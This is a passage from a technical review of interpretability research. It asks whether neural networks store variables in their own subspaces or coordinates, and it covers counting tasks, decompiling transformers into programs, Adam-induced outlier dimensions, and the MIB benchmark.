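In one experiment with interacting processes, Shai and colleagues arranged the five processes in a chain, so that the symbols emitted by earlier ones changed how later ones behaved. Storing each process separately still loses no information, because the observed token reveals every symbol and the model can update each estimate using the symbols it needs. The model settled at ten dimensions. The procedure for finding subspaces doesn't work here, because varying one process changes the ones after it. The evidence for separate storage is therefore the dimension count and the successful regression.

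In a harder case, the researchers added noise by replacing the token with a random one with probability ε. An unlikely symbol from one process may then mean that the whole token is noise, so the other four symbols should get less weight too. The five estimates are no longer independent, and storing them separately makes predictions worse.

The models started with separate storage anyway. At every noise level up to 50%, they dropped to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With 5% noise or less, they stayed close to the noise-free result. With 10% or more, they gradually spread into more dimensions, but the variance was still distributed more like the separate layout than the joint one.

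Shai and colleagues take this as evidence that transformers have a built-in preference for separate storage. Alternatively, gradient descent may learn the separate estimates first because they account for most of what is predictable, and learn to track the links later because doing so improves predictions less. Either explanation would favor separate subspaces in models that don't train long enough to exploit every correlation. Recurrent networks, which process a sequence by updating a single vector, also showed the effect, but less sharply. A simple recurrent network with 32 dimensions used the predicted ten, while one with 64 dimensions used about 16.

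### Sharing space between inputs and estimates

The same experiment gives some evidence about whether models reuse dimensions. The trained token embeddings have about 12 directions of meaningful size, the number needed to record which symbol each process emitted, with two dimensions for each three-symbol process and three for each four-symbol process. The model therefore splits each token into its parts before the first layer runs.

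The layers then add the running estimates, which need ten dimensions. If the model left the symbols in place and wrote the estimates to unused dimensions, the two together could take up 22 dimensions. Yet 11 dimensions account for 95% of the variance after the last layer. The total variance doesn't show which of three explanations is right. The model could be writing each estimate largely in the same directions as the latest symbol from that process, erasing the symbols, or storing the estimates and symbols at such different scales that the smaller ones add little to the variance.

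The 120-dimensional stream had about 100 dimensions to spare, so lack of space doesn't explain the sharing. Tracr would have kept the symbols and the estimates in separate coordinates. In this trained transformer, a test that pooled all layers might show an overlap between symbols and estimates, even if the five processes stayed separate throughout.

### Counts in recurrent networks and transformers

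The estimates in that experiment follow from the way the data were generated. For counting, several programs give the same answers while using different variables. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, used a task in which the input shows between one and 20 object tokens, followed by a trigger token. The network must then produce the same number of response tokens and stop. The researchers compared three programs:

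- The up-down program has one variable, Count, which rises by 1 for every object and falls by 1 for every response. A second variable, Phase, records whether the trigger has appeared.
- The up-up program counts objects and responses separately and stops when the two counts are equal.
- The recomputing program keeps no running count. At every step, it gives each earlier object an Input Value of +1 and each earlier response a value of −1, and adds them all up.

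After three objects and one response, the first program holds a count of 2, the second holds counts of 3 and 1, and the third computes 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 from scratch.

Grant and colleagues trained two-layer transformers and two types of recurrent network, GRUs and LSTMs, and used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for each variable. The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for the version of the task with three kinds of object token. One transformer had no position information, and the other used rotary encoding, a common way to supply it. A dash means no score is listed.

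| Variable | GRU | LSTM | Transformer, no positions | Transformer, rotary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Phase | 0.94 | 0.99 | – | – |
| Number of objects | 0.48 | 0.54 | – | – |
| Number of responses | 0.42 | 0.54 | – | – |
| Input Value | – | – | 0.88 | 0.80 |

The recurrent networks behave like the up-down program, and a learned subspace controls the count almost perfectly. However, the researchers tried only large subspaces, with 16 or 64 dimensions in vectors that typically had 128, and kept the better result, so the scores don't show how few dimensions a count needs. They also fitted a separate rotation for each variable, so the subspaces for Count and Phase didn't have to be orthogonal. A successful count swap has to leave the phase unchanged, which is indirect evidence that the two subspaces are nearly orthogonal.

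Swaps failed more often when the counts were large or far apart, which suggests a continuous representation of the count rather than 20 unrelated codes.

### Why the transformers do not carry a count

A running count depends on the count at the previous token. In a transformer, one position can use another position's result only in a later layer, so passing a count along 20 tokens one step at a time would take about 20 layers, but these models had two.

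Grant and colleagues also tested whether the transformers carried a count in some other way. At the latest position, they replaced the entire residual-stream vector after the first layer with one from a different sequence. With rotary encoding, the model still followed the original sequence 96% of the time, so later outputs depended very little on the vector at that position.

A one-layer transformer without position information shows how recomputing works. On a simplified version of the task, attention at a response token outputs a weighted average:

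output = (s₁v₁ + … + s_n v_n)/(s₁ + … + s_n)

Here vᵢ is the vector that attention takes from token i and sᵢ is that token's weight before normalization. Objects and responses push the average in opposite directions. Adding an extra response's sv to the top of the fraction and its s to the bottom should make the model act as if it had already produced one more response, and adding an extra object's terms should have the opposite effect. The model's stopping point moved as predicted every time.

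The rotary transformers also seem to rely partly on position, because position and count normally rise together. According to the paper's text, IIA for Input Value rises from 0.80 to 0.935 in a variant with filler tokens that break this link, but the results table lists 0.935 under another variant.

The low scores for Count don't prove that these transformers never store a count. An intervention was scored as correct only if the model got every later response right and stopped at the right point. A transformer could recompute the count at each position and use it only for the next prediction, so changing it once would have no lasting effect. Scoring only the next prediction, on inputs where the swap should make the model stop, would test for this kind of count.

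### A case of overlapping directions

The clearest sign that freely trained networks don't always use orthogonal subspaces comes from a recurrent network in the study, a GRU. When objects and responses shared a single token type, DAS controlled the GRU's count only 37% of the time. The score rose to 99% when Grant and colleagues replaced the rotation in DAS with an invertible linear map, which allows variables to lie along non-orthogonal directions.

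The layout (a + b, b) shows how this can happen. Suppose the base has a = 0 and b = 0, so its vector is (0, 0), and the source has a = 1 and b = 1, so its vector is (2, 1). Replacing only the base's a with the source's should give (1, 0). Swapping along the direction (1, 0) instead gives (2, 0), which decodes to a = 2. Swapping along (1, −1)/√2 gives (0.5, −0.5), which decodes to the correct a = 1 but changes b to −0.5. An invertible map allows a to be computed as the first coordinate minus the second, swapped, and written back along (1, 0), which gives the correct vector (1, 0).

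The GRU had 128 dimensions and only a couple of variables to store, so it had plenty of room to keep them orthogonal. An LSTM trained on the same task reached 0.96 with an ordinary rotation, so the outcome depends on the type of network as well as the task. However, the linear maps also reached about 0.98 for the two counts in the up-up program, which is possible because Count is the difference between them. Grant and colleagues therefore conclude only that a linear map can recover and control Count and Phase in this GRU, not that the GRU stores them as distinct variables.

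Wider GRUs tended to have higher IIA on the version with three object types. The researchers suggest this is because two subspaces are more likely to be orthogonal in a space with more dimensions, just as random planes in such a space are nearly orthogonal by chance.

They also ran this section's only test of individual coordinates, using an LSTM with 20-dimensional state vectors. Two of its neurons closely tracked the count. Swapping both gave an IIA of 0.399, with no consistent pattern in the errors. In an LSTM of the same size, swapping a single direction found with a linear map gave 0.826. The count in this network therefore extends beyond those two coordinates. But the researchers picked them by their correlation with the count, and a learned mask might have found a better set. The result also may not carry over to transformers, because an LSTM applies nonlinear functions to each entry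 of its state separately and so lacks the rotation symmetry of a transformer's residual stream.

### Extracting programs from trained transformers

The counting study required proposing programs and testing them one at a time. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* instead derives the variables from the trained weights.

Before the first layer, the stream is E·token + P·pos. Here `token` and `pos` are one-hot codes for the token and its position, and the columns of E and P are the directions in which the model stores each value. An attention head averages the streams at earlier positions and multiplies the result by a matrix V. Its output is therefore VE times the average of `token`, plus VP times the average of `pos`. These two averages become new variables, with VE and VP as their storage directions. Repeating this layer by layer, and treating each MLP's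 output as another variable, gives

x = C₁v₁ + C₂v₂ + … + C_n v_n

where the v's are the program's variables and each matrix C holds the directions for one of them. The equation is exact if one can replace layer normalization with a fixed linear operation, which the researchers check for each model.

The full program is enormous because every path through the network gets its own variable. The method learns which variables and connections it can remove without changing the model's behavior, then replaces the remaining matrices and MLPs with simple named operations where it can. For one four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string, this cut the program from 16,201,616 lines to three. For a one-layer model on the same task, the program shrank from 56 lines to three.

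The researchers trained models on inputs shorter than 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 51 to 150. They counted a decompilation as successful if the program matched the model's predictions on at least 90% of inputs.

| Tasks | Number of tasks | Successfully decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic, worked on longer inputs | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic, failed on longer inputs | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, worked on longer inputs | 14 | 9 |
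| Formal languages, failed on longer inputs | 3 | 0 |

In the formal-language tasks, the model reads a string one symbol at a time and predicts which symbols may come next. Decompilation succeeded on 17 of the 22 tasks on which the model generalized, and on none of the other six. Some failures may reflect the method's assumptions. For example, the researchers could decompile the models for brackets nested up to 2, 4 and 12 levels deep, but not the model for 3 levels, because its layer normalization couldn't be made linear.

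The extracted programs show which variables to look for in these models:

| Task | What the program computes along the way |
|---|---|
| Find the most frequent character | The share of each character in the string |
| Copy a string without repeated tokens | The previous token at each position, then the token to output next |
| Sort a list of numbers | A weighted mix of the larger numbers, dominated by the smallest of them, which an MLP turns into a single choice |
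| Check brackets up to four levels deep | The shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers |
| Count upward from one number to another | Nothing for the basic step, since one matrix maps each number to the next, while attention handles the start and the end |

The bracket program's MLP uses the shares of start markers, opening brackets and closing brackets to determine which symbols can come next. The program doesn't compute nesting depth as a separate variable first. After a start marker, two opening brackets and one closing bracket, the shares are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The bracket shares differ by 1/4, which equals the start marker's share, so the depth is 1. The models for two and 12 levels gave opening and closing brackets unequal attention, so their shares differ from the symbols' proportions in the input. Searching all three models for a coordinate that holds the depth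 or the number of opening brackets could easily miss what they use.

### Linear storage without a layout

In the equation for x, the stream is a linear sum of the program's variables. This follows from the architecture and the assumption about normalization, so it also holds for models that the method fails to simplify. The variables' subspaces don't have to be orthogonal. Those of two variables u and v are orthogonal only if C_uᵀC_v is zero. For the current token and the average of earlier tokens, this condition is EᵀVE = 0, which is easy to check but isn't part of the decompilation.

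The one-hot codes in the extracted programs can also be misleading, because they only label a variable's values, which the model can store in far fewer dimensions. A `pos` variable with 150 values has 150 entries in the program, but some models had residual streams with as few as 16 dimensions, where 150 directions can't all be orthogonal.

Rotating the stream changes every C but leaves the program exactly the same, so the extracted programs contain no information about coordinates.

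### Intermediate states that only appear by design

A comparison from August 2026 shows what can happen when training rewards only the answer. Belay (2026), in *Towards Computational Provenance*, wanted generated text to carry evidence of a model's internal state and needed a state that the model was certain to use. The task takes four numbers from 0 to 15 and has two intermediate values:

z₂ = (a + b + c) mod 16
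z₃ = (5z₂ + d) mod 16
answer = z₃ mod 8

For the input 1, 1, 2, 1, z₂ is 4, z₃ is 5 and the answer is 5.

In the engineered version, one small transformer reads a, b and c and must output one of 16 states for z₂. A second transformer receives only that state and d, and outputs z₃, which is the final layer's only input. Training also supplied the correct z₂ and z₃. In all three models trained to check this, changing z₂ altered z₃ and the answer as the formulas require. The design leaves no other route to the answer, so the result doesn't show how an ordinary transformer would store these values.

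Belay then trained three ordinary four-layer transformers, with 128-dimensional streams, on the answers alone. All three got every answer right. In one of them, Belay used linear probes to look for z₂ at 20 combinations of layer and token position. The best probe accuracy was 23.80% for z₂, compared with 6.25% for guessing, and 45.54% for z₂ mod 8, compared with 12.5% for guessing. None of the 20 sites met the standard set in advance, so Belay did not test swaps or probe the other two models.

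The formulas may explain why the model has no clear z₂. The answer depends only on the remainder after division by 8, so a model never has to distinguish a z₂ of 4 from a z₂ of 12. It doesn't need z₂ at all, because the answer also equals (5a + 5b + 5c + d) mod 8, a single weighted sum. Probes partly recovered z₂ mod 8, so the stream contains some information about it, but they might recover as much from a model that computes the sum without first computing z₂. Probes couldn't read z₂ well in this model, whereas in Darade and Thorat's base-conversion model they could read intermediate values even though the answer didn't use them.

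Belay calls this a bounded negative result. The probes were linear and covered 20 sites in one model, so z₂ could be encoded nonlinearly or spread over several positions.

### Own subspaces, but few tests of coordinates

Among these studies, the evidence that variables have their own subspaces is strongest where the researchers knew from the data which quantities a good predictor must track. It is weaker or missing where a model can solve the task with other variables.

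| Study | Evidence for own subspaces | Test of coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Moderate: a few directions control names and numbers, but the test doesn't show that each set excludes the other | None |
| Shai and colleagues | Strong: few dimensions and little overlap between processes | None |
| Grant and colleagues | Good for most recurrent networks, with one likely case of overlap; in transformers, for Input Value only | Two neurons in an LSTM, which failed |
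| *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* | None either way: variables add linearly, at unknown angles | None |
| Belay | None: probes didn't find the expected variable | None |

Rotating the network's vectors would change only one measurement in the table, the swap of two LSTM neurons, so the others don't test whether a variable has its own coordinates.

Shai and colleagues' models would be a good place to check whether a process gets its own coordinates, because the subspaces are already known. Let the two columns of U be orthogonal unit vectors spanning the plane for one process. The diagonal entries of UUᵀ show how much of the plane lies along each coordinate, and they add up to 2. If the process had two coordinates of its own, two entries would be close to 1 and the rest close to 0. For a randomly oriented plane in a 120-dimensional stream, the entries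 would average 0.017 and none would be near 1.

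## Why ordinary training makes some coordinates special

Adam, the optimizer used to train most transformers, updates weights in a way that depends on the coordinate axes. The architecture works nearly the same under any rotation of the residual stream, and random starting weights favor no axis. If all of training were independent of rotation, a variable's subspace would end up at a random angle to the coordinates. Most of the evidence for Adam's effect concerns coordinates with unusually large values, and a large coordinate doesn't necessarily hold a variable.

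### How Adam depends on the axes

Plain gradient descent subtracts a multiple of the gradient g from the weights:

w ← w − ηg

Here η is the learning rate. If we describe the weights in rotated axes, the gradient and the step rotate in the same way. The same holds for gradient descent with momentum, which adds up past gradients.

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight: m, the average gradient, and v, the average squared gradient. Its update is

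w ← w − η m/(√v + ε)

with separate values of m and v for each weight and a tiny constant ε that prevents division by zero. On the first step, after a standard correction for the averages' starting at zero, m is g and √v is |g|. Each weight therefore moves by almost exactly η, and only the sign of its gradient matters.

For example, a model might have two weights, a and b, and the loss 5a² + b²/2. At a = b = 1, the gradient is (10, 1). If we instead train the rotated weights p = (a − b)/√2 and q = (a + b)/√2, the gradient at the same point is (6.36, 7.78). The table shows the first step from this point with a learning rate of 0.1, converted back to a and b.

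| Optimizer | Axes used in training | New a | New b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Original | 0 | 0.90 |
| Gradient descent | Rotated | 0 | 0.90 |
| Adam | Original | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Adam | Rotated | 0.86 | 1.00 |

In the original axes, Adam moves b as far as a, although b's gradient is ten times smaller. In the rotated axes, a's large gradient determines the sign of the gradients for both p and q, so Adam lowers p and q equally and b doesn't move.

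In a transformer, a and b could be an MLP neuron's output weights to two coordinates of the stream. Rotating the stream rotates those weights, so Adam trains a different model, even though the architecture can express the same functions either way.

The example suggests that Adam might favor aligned quantities because it can give each quantity its own step size only if each has its own weight. This is an intuition from a single step, and Caples and Neuhaus list the exact mechanism as an open question.

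Adam's update rule is also the same for every coordinate. Swapping two coordinates, or flipping the sign of one, swaps or flips their updates in the same way. Adam can make the axes as a group special, but chance determines which coordinates stand out.

### Outlier dimensions in BERT

Researchers noticed special coordinates before they suspected that the optimizer caused them. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) looked for coordinates whose LayerNorm gain and bias were both at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half of the layers. BERT-base, a language model with a 768-dimensional stream, had two such coordinates, 308 and 381.

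Setting the gains and biases of coordinates 308 and 381 to zero in all 12 layers changes only 48 of the model's 110 million parameters, but it raised the loss on predicting hidden words from 2.30 to 4.53. Doing the same to random pairs of coordinates raised the loss to 2.31 on average. The two coordinates also mattered for different tasks. In fine-tuned models, disabling 308 lowered the score for judging sentence similarity by 23.4 points and the score for judging grammaticality by 2.2, while disabling 381 lowered them by 4.4 and 22.2 points respectively.

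However, when Kovaleva and colleagues disabled both coordinates before fine-tuning, no task lost more than 2.9 points. The model could therefore learn the tasks without these coordinates, although it had come to rely on them during pretraining.

Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, found a possible role for BERT's outlier dimensions 308 and 381. The size of the stream's values there correlated with how often the current token occurred in the pretraining data, much more strongly than at random coordinates. Without these two dimensions, BERT predicted common tokens more often and rare ones less often, and its attention heads no longer tended to focus on special tokens and punctuation.

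Token frequency is therefore a candidate for a variable stored in particular coordinates, but the two coordinates that track it behave differently across layers. Coordinate 381 correlates with frequency most strongly in the middle layers, where disabling it also does the most harm. Coordinate 308 correlates most strongly in the early layers, but disabling it harms word prediction most in the late layers. This damage doesn't show how much information a coordinate carries, because zeroing one that is normally very large produces vectors unlike any that arose in training. Swapping the coordinate's value between a common and a rare token would be a better test.

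The positions of the outliers look arbitrary, as expected given that Adam treats all axes alike. Puccetti and colleagues found outliers at coordinates 218 and 674 in a BERT model trained from a different random starting point. They also found two in a vision transformer, where removing both lowered accuracy on a 100-category task from 92.5% to 84.9%. They found none in protein and audio models, possibly because those models have vocabularies of only 30 to 40 tokens.

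### Tracing the outliers to the optimizer

In 2023, Anthropic researchers asked why such large values line up with coordinates. They studied a 200-million-parameter model with a 1,280-dimensional residual stream. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value on at least one token.

To avoid relying on a threshold, they computed the kurtosis of the entries in one token's vector. This is the measure described earlier for probe weights, but without subtracting 3, so a normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If the network stored everything along random directions, the entries would be roughly normal. The model's kurtosis was far above 3, and randomly rotating the same vectors reduced it to almost exactly 3.

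The researchers first suspected LayerNorm. They replaced it with a version of RMSNorm that has one gain for the whole vector, so it treats all axes alike, but the outliers remained. They next considered arithmetic rounding errors. Rotating the trained model barely changed its loss, which made rounding in the trained model an unlikely cause.

They then trained two models with fixed random rotations between the layers and the stream. In the first, every layer used the same rotation. The stream's kurtosis was about 3, but the vectors still had outliers along the axes in which the layers stored their weights. In the second, each read from or write to the stream had its own rotation, and the outliers almost disappeared. The outliers therefore seem to arise when many layers update weights in the same axes.

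Both models trained as well as an ordinary one. If aligning quantities with the axes made learning much faster, the model with a different rotation at every step should have learned more slowly, so the alignment looks more like a side effect than a requirement. The researchers tentatively attributed it to Adam, the strongest remaining source of dependence on the axes.

Caples and Neuhaus tested this directly in 2024 by training the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with two optimizers. Kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam but stayed at about 3 throughout training with gradient descent plus momentum. Both models reached the same loss, though gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps, so the difference doesn't come from one model having learned less.

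### Adam in a rotated basis

OrthoAdam, introduced by Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, keeps Adam's speed but changes its axes. For each set of weights, it draws a random rotation Q before training and keeps it fixed. At every step, it computes

ḡ = Qg
s̄ = m̄/(√v̄ + ε)
w ← w − ηQᵀs̄

where m̄ and v̄ are Adam's averages for the rotated gradient ḡ. This corresponds to the last row of the two-weight table. The model's own weights and computations stay in their usual axes.

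Kaul and colleagues compared optimizers on a GPT-2-style model with 130 million parameters. All the models in the table used a single normalization gain and softmax-1, a modified softmax that lets an attention head attend to nothing. The two gradient-descent runs were eight times as long as the others.

| Optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp, which also rescales each weight's step | 70.5 | 27.4 |
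| Gradient descent with momentum | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| Gradient descent without momentum | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

OrthoAdam removed the outliers. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, OrthoAdam and softmax-1 together lowered kurtosis from 351.9 to 3.0 at tokens other than the first, without increasing perplexity.

But OrthoAdam doesn't remove outliers by itself. In the 130-million-parameter model, kurtosis rose to 323.0 with the ordinary softmax, 188.4 with LayerNorm and 380.9 with an RMSNorm that has a gain for every coordinate. In a Llama-style model, kurtosis at tokens other than the first was 169.5 with OrthoAdam and the ordinary softmax, compared with 170.0 for Adam. Using softmax-1 with OrthoAdam reduced it to 6.9.

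The effect of separate gains makes sense because during training they are extra weights tied to individual coordinates, even though one can fold them into the next matrix afterward. The effect of the softmax is harder to explain, because it doesn't act on the stream's coordinates. If the whole training process were symmetric under rotation, kurtosis would be about 3 with either softmax, so something else in these runs must still have depended on the axes.

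He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, also concluded that the optimizer is only part of the cause. They attribute extreme outliers to the combination of normalization layers and separate step sizes for each weight. Their version of kurtosis compares the typical sizes of the coordinates over many inputs. It is 1 when all the sizes are equal and reaches the number of coordinates in the stream when one coordinate dominates.

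Changing either the optimizer or the normalization layers reduced kurtosis. SOAP, an optimizer that runs Adam in rotated axes and adapts the rotation during training, reduced kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 in a 125-million-parameter model and improved its perplexity. Removing the normalization layers, with other changes to keep training stable, held kurtosis below 10 in a seven-billion-parameter model, compared with over 600 in the standard design.

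Normalization can't be selecting the axes, because outliers also appeared with a version that has no gains and no mean subtraction. He and colleagues link normalization's role to how similar the vectors for different inputs become. In one 1.2-billion-parameter model, the layer with the most extreme kurtosis, over 1,000, also had the most similar vectors, with an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Vectors that similar share a large component, and the optimizer could determine whether that component lies along a few coordinates or spreads over all of them.

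### Large coordinates and coordinates that hold variables

A coordinate that has the same value on every input carries no information about the input. Suppose one coordinate is always 50, and another is 1 when an addition has a carry and 0 when it doesn't. A search for outliers finds the first coordinate, even though only the second holds a variable.

A network can also give every variable its own coordinates without any outliers. Brösamle's hand-built transformer stores every bit as +1 or −1, so all its coordinates are the same size. When the two values are equally common, the vector's kurtosis is 1, the lowest possible. Kurtosis can show that the axes aren't arbitrary, but not what any coordinate means.

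Researchers disagree about whether the outlier coordinates in trained models carry meaningful content. Kaul and colleagues suspect that they are only artifacts of the optimizer, because the same coordinates stand out on every input. Puccetti and colleagues found that outliers correlate with token frequency, which suggests that they do carry content, and Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that features found by sparse autoencoders align with outlier coordinates. These views are compatible if an outlier's value is a large constant plus a smaller part that varies with the input.

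*Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (Dewage, Pensky and colleagues, 2026) shows how persistent the special coordinates are. The researchers searched the attention weights of 11 pretrained models for coordinates whose total reading or writing weight was more than four standard deviations above average. BERT's coordinates 308 and 381 appeared again. Attention wrote unusually strongly to 308 in eight layers, while 381 stood out mainly in the matrices that determine where heads attend. In LLaMA-2-7B, attention wrote strongly to coordinate 1512 in all 32 layers.

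Dewage and colleagues call such coordinates candidate "write channels". These channels resemble a compiled model's reserved slots, but a coordinate that many heads write to could just as well hold a mixture of many variables. The ablations removed large weights and large components of the weight matrices throughout the attention layers, so they didn't test what any one channel does.

*S2D* (Chavan, Lele and colleagues, 2026) studied outliers in the MLP layers of three image encoders, CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2. Models with more pretraining had larger outliers, although the three also differ in other ways. In the fifth layer, the three strongest components of the weight matrix accounted for 14% of the largest activation in CLIP and 95% in SigLIP2. These components are directions, so their strength explains why a layer's output can be large but not why it should line up with a coordinate axis.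 SigLIP2 still had large outliers after fine-tuning with Muon, an optimizer designed to avoid them, which suggests that changing the optimizer after pretraining doesn't easily remove them.

A direction can also be important without being a coordinate. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, measured the streams of 18 language models relative to the direction that the final matrix uses for the predicted token. On prompts with one-word answers, the structure most closely tied to this direction took up fewer than 20 effective dimensions out of thousands. Rotating the stream would also rotate this direction, so a model can have this structure even if its coordinates are arbitrary.

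### Partially canonical axes

Finding out whether coordinates carry meaning requires comparing their values with something outside the model. De Varda and colleagues did this for 12 language models from six families, using the rotation test with best-match correlations as the score.

De Varda and colleagues first used 627 sentences to compare the coordinates of Pythia-160M with those of 11 other models and a second Pythia-160M trained from a different random start. The average matching score was 0.27 in the native basis and 0.25 after a random rotation, a difference of 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027). The native basis scored higher in all 12 comparisons. The two Pythia-160M models had the highest score, 0.30, but rotation lowered it by about as much as it lowered the others.

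They next compared the models with brain scans of people reading the same sentences. Random rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. The correlation fell for all 12 models in both experiments.

The third set of targets was linguistic features, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. For these, the table also shows the scores after the best single rotation shared by all the features.

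| Feature | Native score minus random score | Models with a higher native score | Score after the best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct endings on invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.679 |
| Grammatical sentences | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.782 |
| Correct categories, such as caterpillars as insects | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.589 |
| Sensory ratings of words | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.583 |
| Emotional ratings of words | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.598 |

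The best rotation beat the native basis for every model and every target. Fitting a separate rotation to each task gave almost the same scores as the shared one, so having to represent all the features at once doesn't alone explain the native basis's lower scores. But the scoring lets several features match the same axis, so a high-scoring shared rotation doesn't show that each feature has its own dimension.

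In all 12 models, linear probes for these features also concentrated their weights on fewer coordinates in the native basis than after random rotations. De Varda and colleagues suggest that such sparse readouts might reduce interference between features, but they didn't test this.

One study compared pairs of Pythia models at 29 points during training, in five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, to see when the preference for the native basis develops. Before training, the native basis scored 0.003 higher than a random rotation, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. By the end, the gap averaged 0.014 and had grown in every size. Most of the increase came after about step 30,000 of 143,000. This timing fits a gradual effect of the optimizer better than an effect built into the architecture, though the study did not vary the optimizer.

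### What a small, consistent gap means

The difference had the same sign in all 12 comparisons between models, so their coordinates can't be completely arbitrary. But the models are far from having a separate coordinate for each feature. The native basis gains at most 0.054 over a random rotation, while the best rotation reaches 0.58 to 0.78.

In the brain data, the native basis is closer to the middle. When de Varda and colleagues included all the language-related parts of the scans, it scored about a third of the way from random rotations to the best rotation in both experiments. In the first experiment, random rotations scored 0.037, the native basis 0.044 and the best rotation 0.057.

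An average gap doesn't show how alignment is distributed across targets. A rise from 0.25 to 0.27 could mean that every target matches a coordinate slightly better than chance, or that 4% of targets match closely, at 0.75, while the other 96% match at 0.25.

Outliers alone could also produce a gap by lowering the score after a random rotation. De Varda and colleagues put all coordinates on the same scale, which prevents this if they did it before rotating, as the order of their description suggests. A related problem appeared in the late layers of GPT-2 XL, where every coordinate shares a common direction. This made the advantage in the second brain experiment marginal under an alternative scoring rule that counts only positive correlations, but the other conclusions held.

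The targets also differ from program variables. De Varda and colleagues average the residual stream over all the tokens in a sentence or a word, which would blur a count that changes from token to token. Their results make it less likely that language models give every property its own coordinate, but their experiments don't test where a model stores the carry in an addition.

### MLP neurons and residual-stream coordinates

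There is more reason to expect individual MLP neurons to be meaningful than residual-stream coordinates, because the MLP applies its nonlinearity to each neuron separately. Suppose two neurons receive 1 and −1. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the output is (1, 0). Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Rotating before the nonlinearity and reversing the rotation afterward therefore changes the function, so the neurons' axes matter whichever optimizer trains the model.

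Several studies from 2026 suggest that these axes are useful for describing what models do. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for describing a model's features as the directions found by sparse autoencoders. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that most neurons can be understood individually, and estimated that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), by Anthropic researchers, found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once, though it may contribute different concepts on different inputs.

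These findings don't carry over directly to the residual stream, because a neuron can have one clear function and still write its output along a direction that mixes all the coordinates. De Varda and colleagues report that the native axes come much closer to the best rotation in convolutional networks for perception. The difference between neurons and coordinates may help explain this, since units in such networks usually have their own nonlinearities. De Varda and colleagues suggest another explanation, that language requires the same vector to serve many purposes.

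They also propose a way for neuron tuning to pass into the stream. An MLP layer adds to coordinate i the sum

W_i1 n_1 + W_i2 n_2 + … + W_ik n_k

where the n's are the activations of its k neurons and the W's are the weights with which they write to that coordinate. If a few of these weights are much larger than the rest, the coordinate will follow the corresponding neurons. Adam updates each of these weights with its own step size, so it could favor such an arrangement.

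The imbalance would have to be large. Suppose a layer has 3,072 neurons whose activations are independent and vary equally, and all but one write to a coordinate with the same weight. If the remaining neuron's weight is 20 times as large, its correlation with the layer's contribution to that coordinate is only 0.34. A correlation of 0.7 requires a weight about 55 times as large, and contributions from other layers weaken the neuron's correlation with the coordinate further. A smaller imbalance would be enough if the other neurons were mostly inactive.

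Kaul and colleagues observed that a model's largest weights include those that write to its outlier coordinates. These weights could help carry the tuning of individual neurons into the residual stream, but only if a few neurons account for most of the weight into a coordinate. If all the neurons write strongly to a coordinate, it becomes large without tracking any one of them. De Varda and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether the stream's most privileged coordinates get their input from similarly privileged neurons.

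## Locating variables in pretrained language models

A language model trained on ordinary text has to fit far more into its residual stream than a small model that only counts or adds, so its variables are more likely to overlap. Researchers also don't know in advance which variables it computes, so they have to propose a program, such as "find the correct option, then give its letter", and test whether swapping part of the stream changes the answer as the program predicts.

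*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), applies several kinds of swap to the same variables in the same models. Its track on variables compares coordinate masks, which can select only native coordinates, with distributed alignment search (DAS), which can select a subspace at any angle.

### The variables in the benchmark

Three groups of tasks test variables in the residual stream:

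- Multiple choice: The program finds the position of the correct option among four, then looks up the letter next to it. This gives two variables, the answer position and the answer token. Suppose the correct option comes fourth in the base, where the letters are A to D, and second in the source, where its letter is Q. Swapping the answer position should make the model answer B, while swapping the answer token should make it answer Q. Some questions ask for the color of an object that the prompt has just described. Others come from ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school science questions.
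- Two-digit addition: The variable is the carry from the ones to the tens. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, which has no carry, the swap should change the answer from 42 to 32.
- City attributes: The variables are a city's country, continent and language. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, introduced this task. Swapping Tokyo's continent into a prompt about Paris should change the completion of "Paris is in the continent of" to Asia, but people in Paris should still speak French.

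Mueller and colleagues tried a few token positions at each layer and kept the best one. They compared DAS with swapping the whole vector and with masks that select coordinates, principal components, or the features of a sparse autoencoder.

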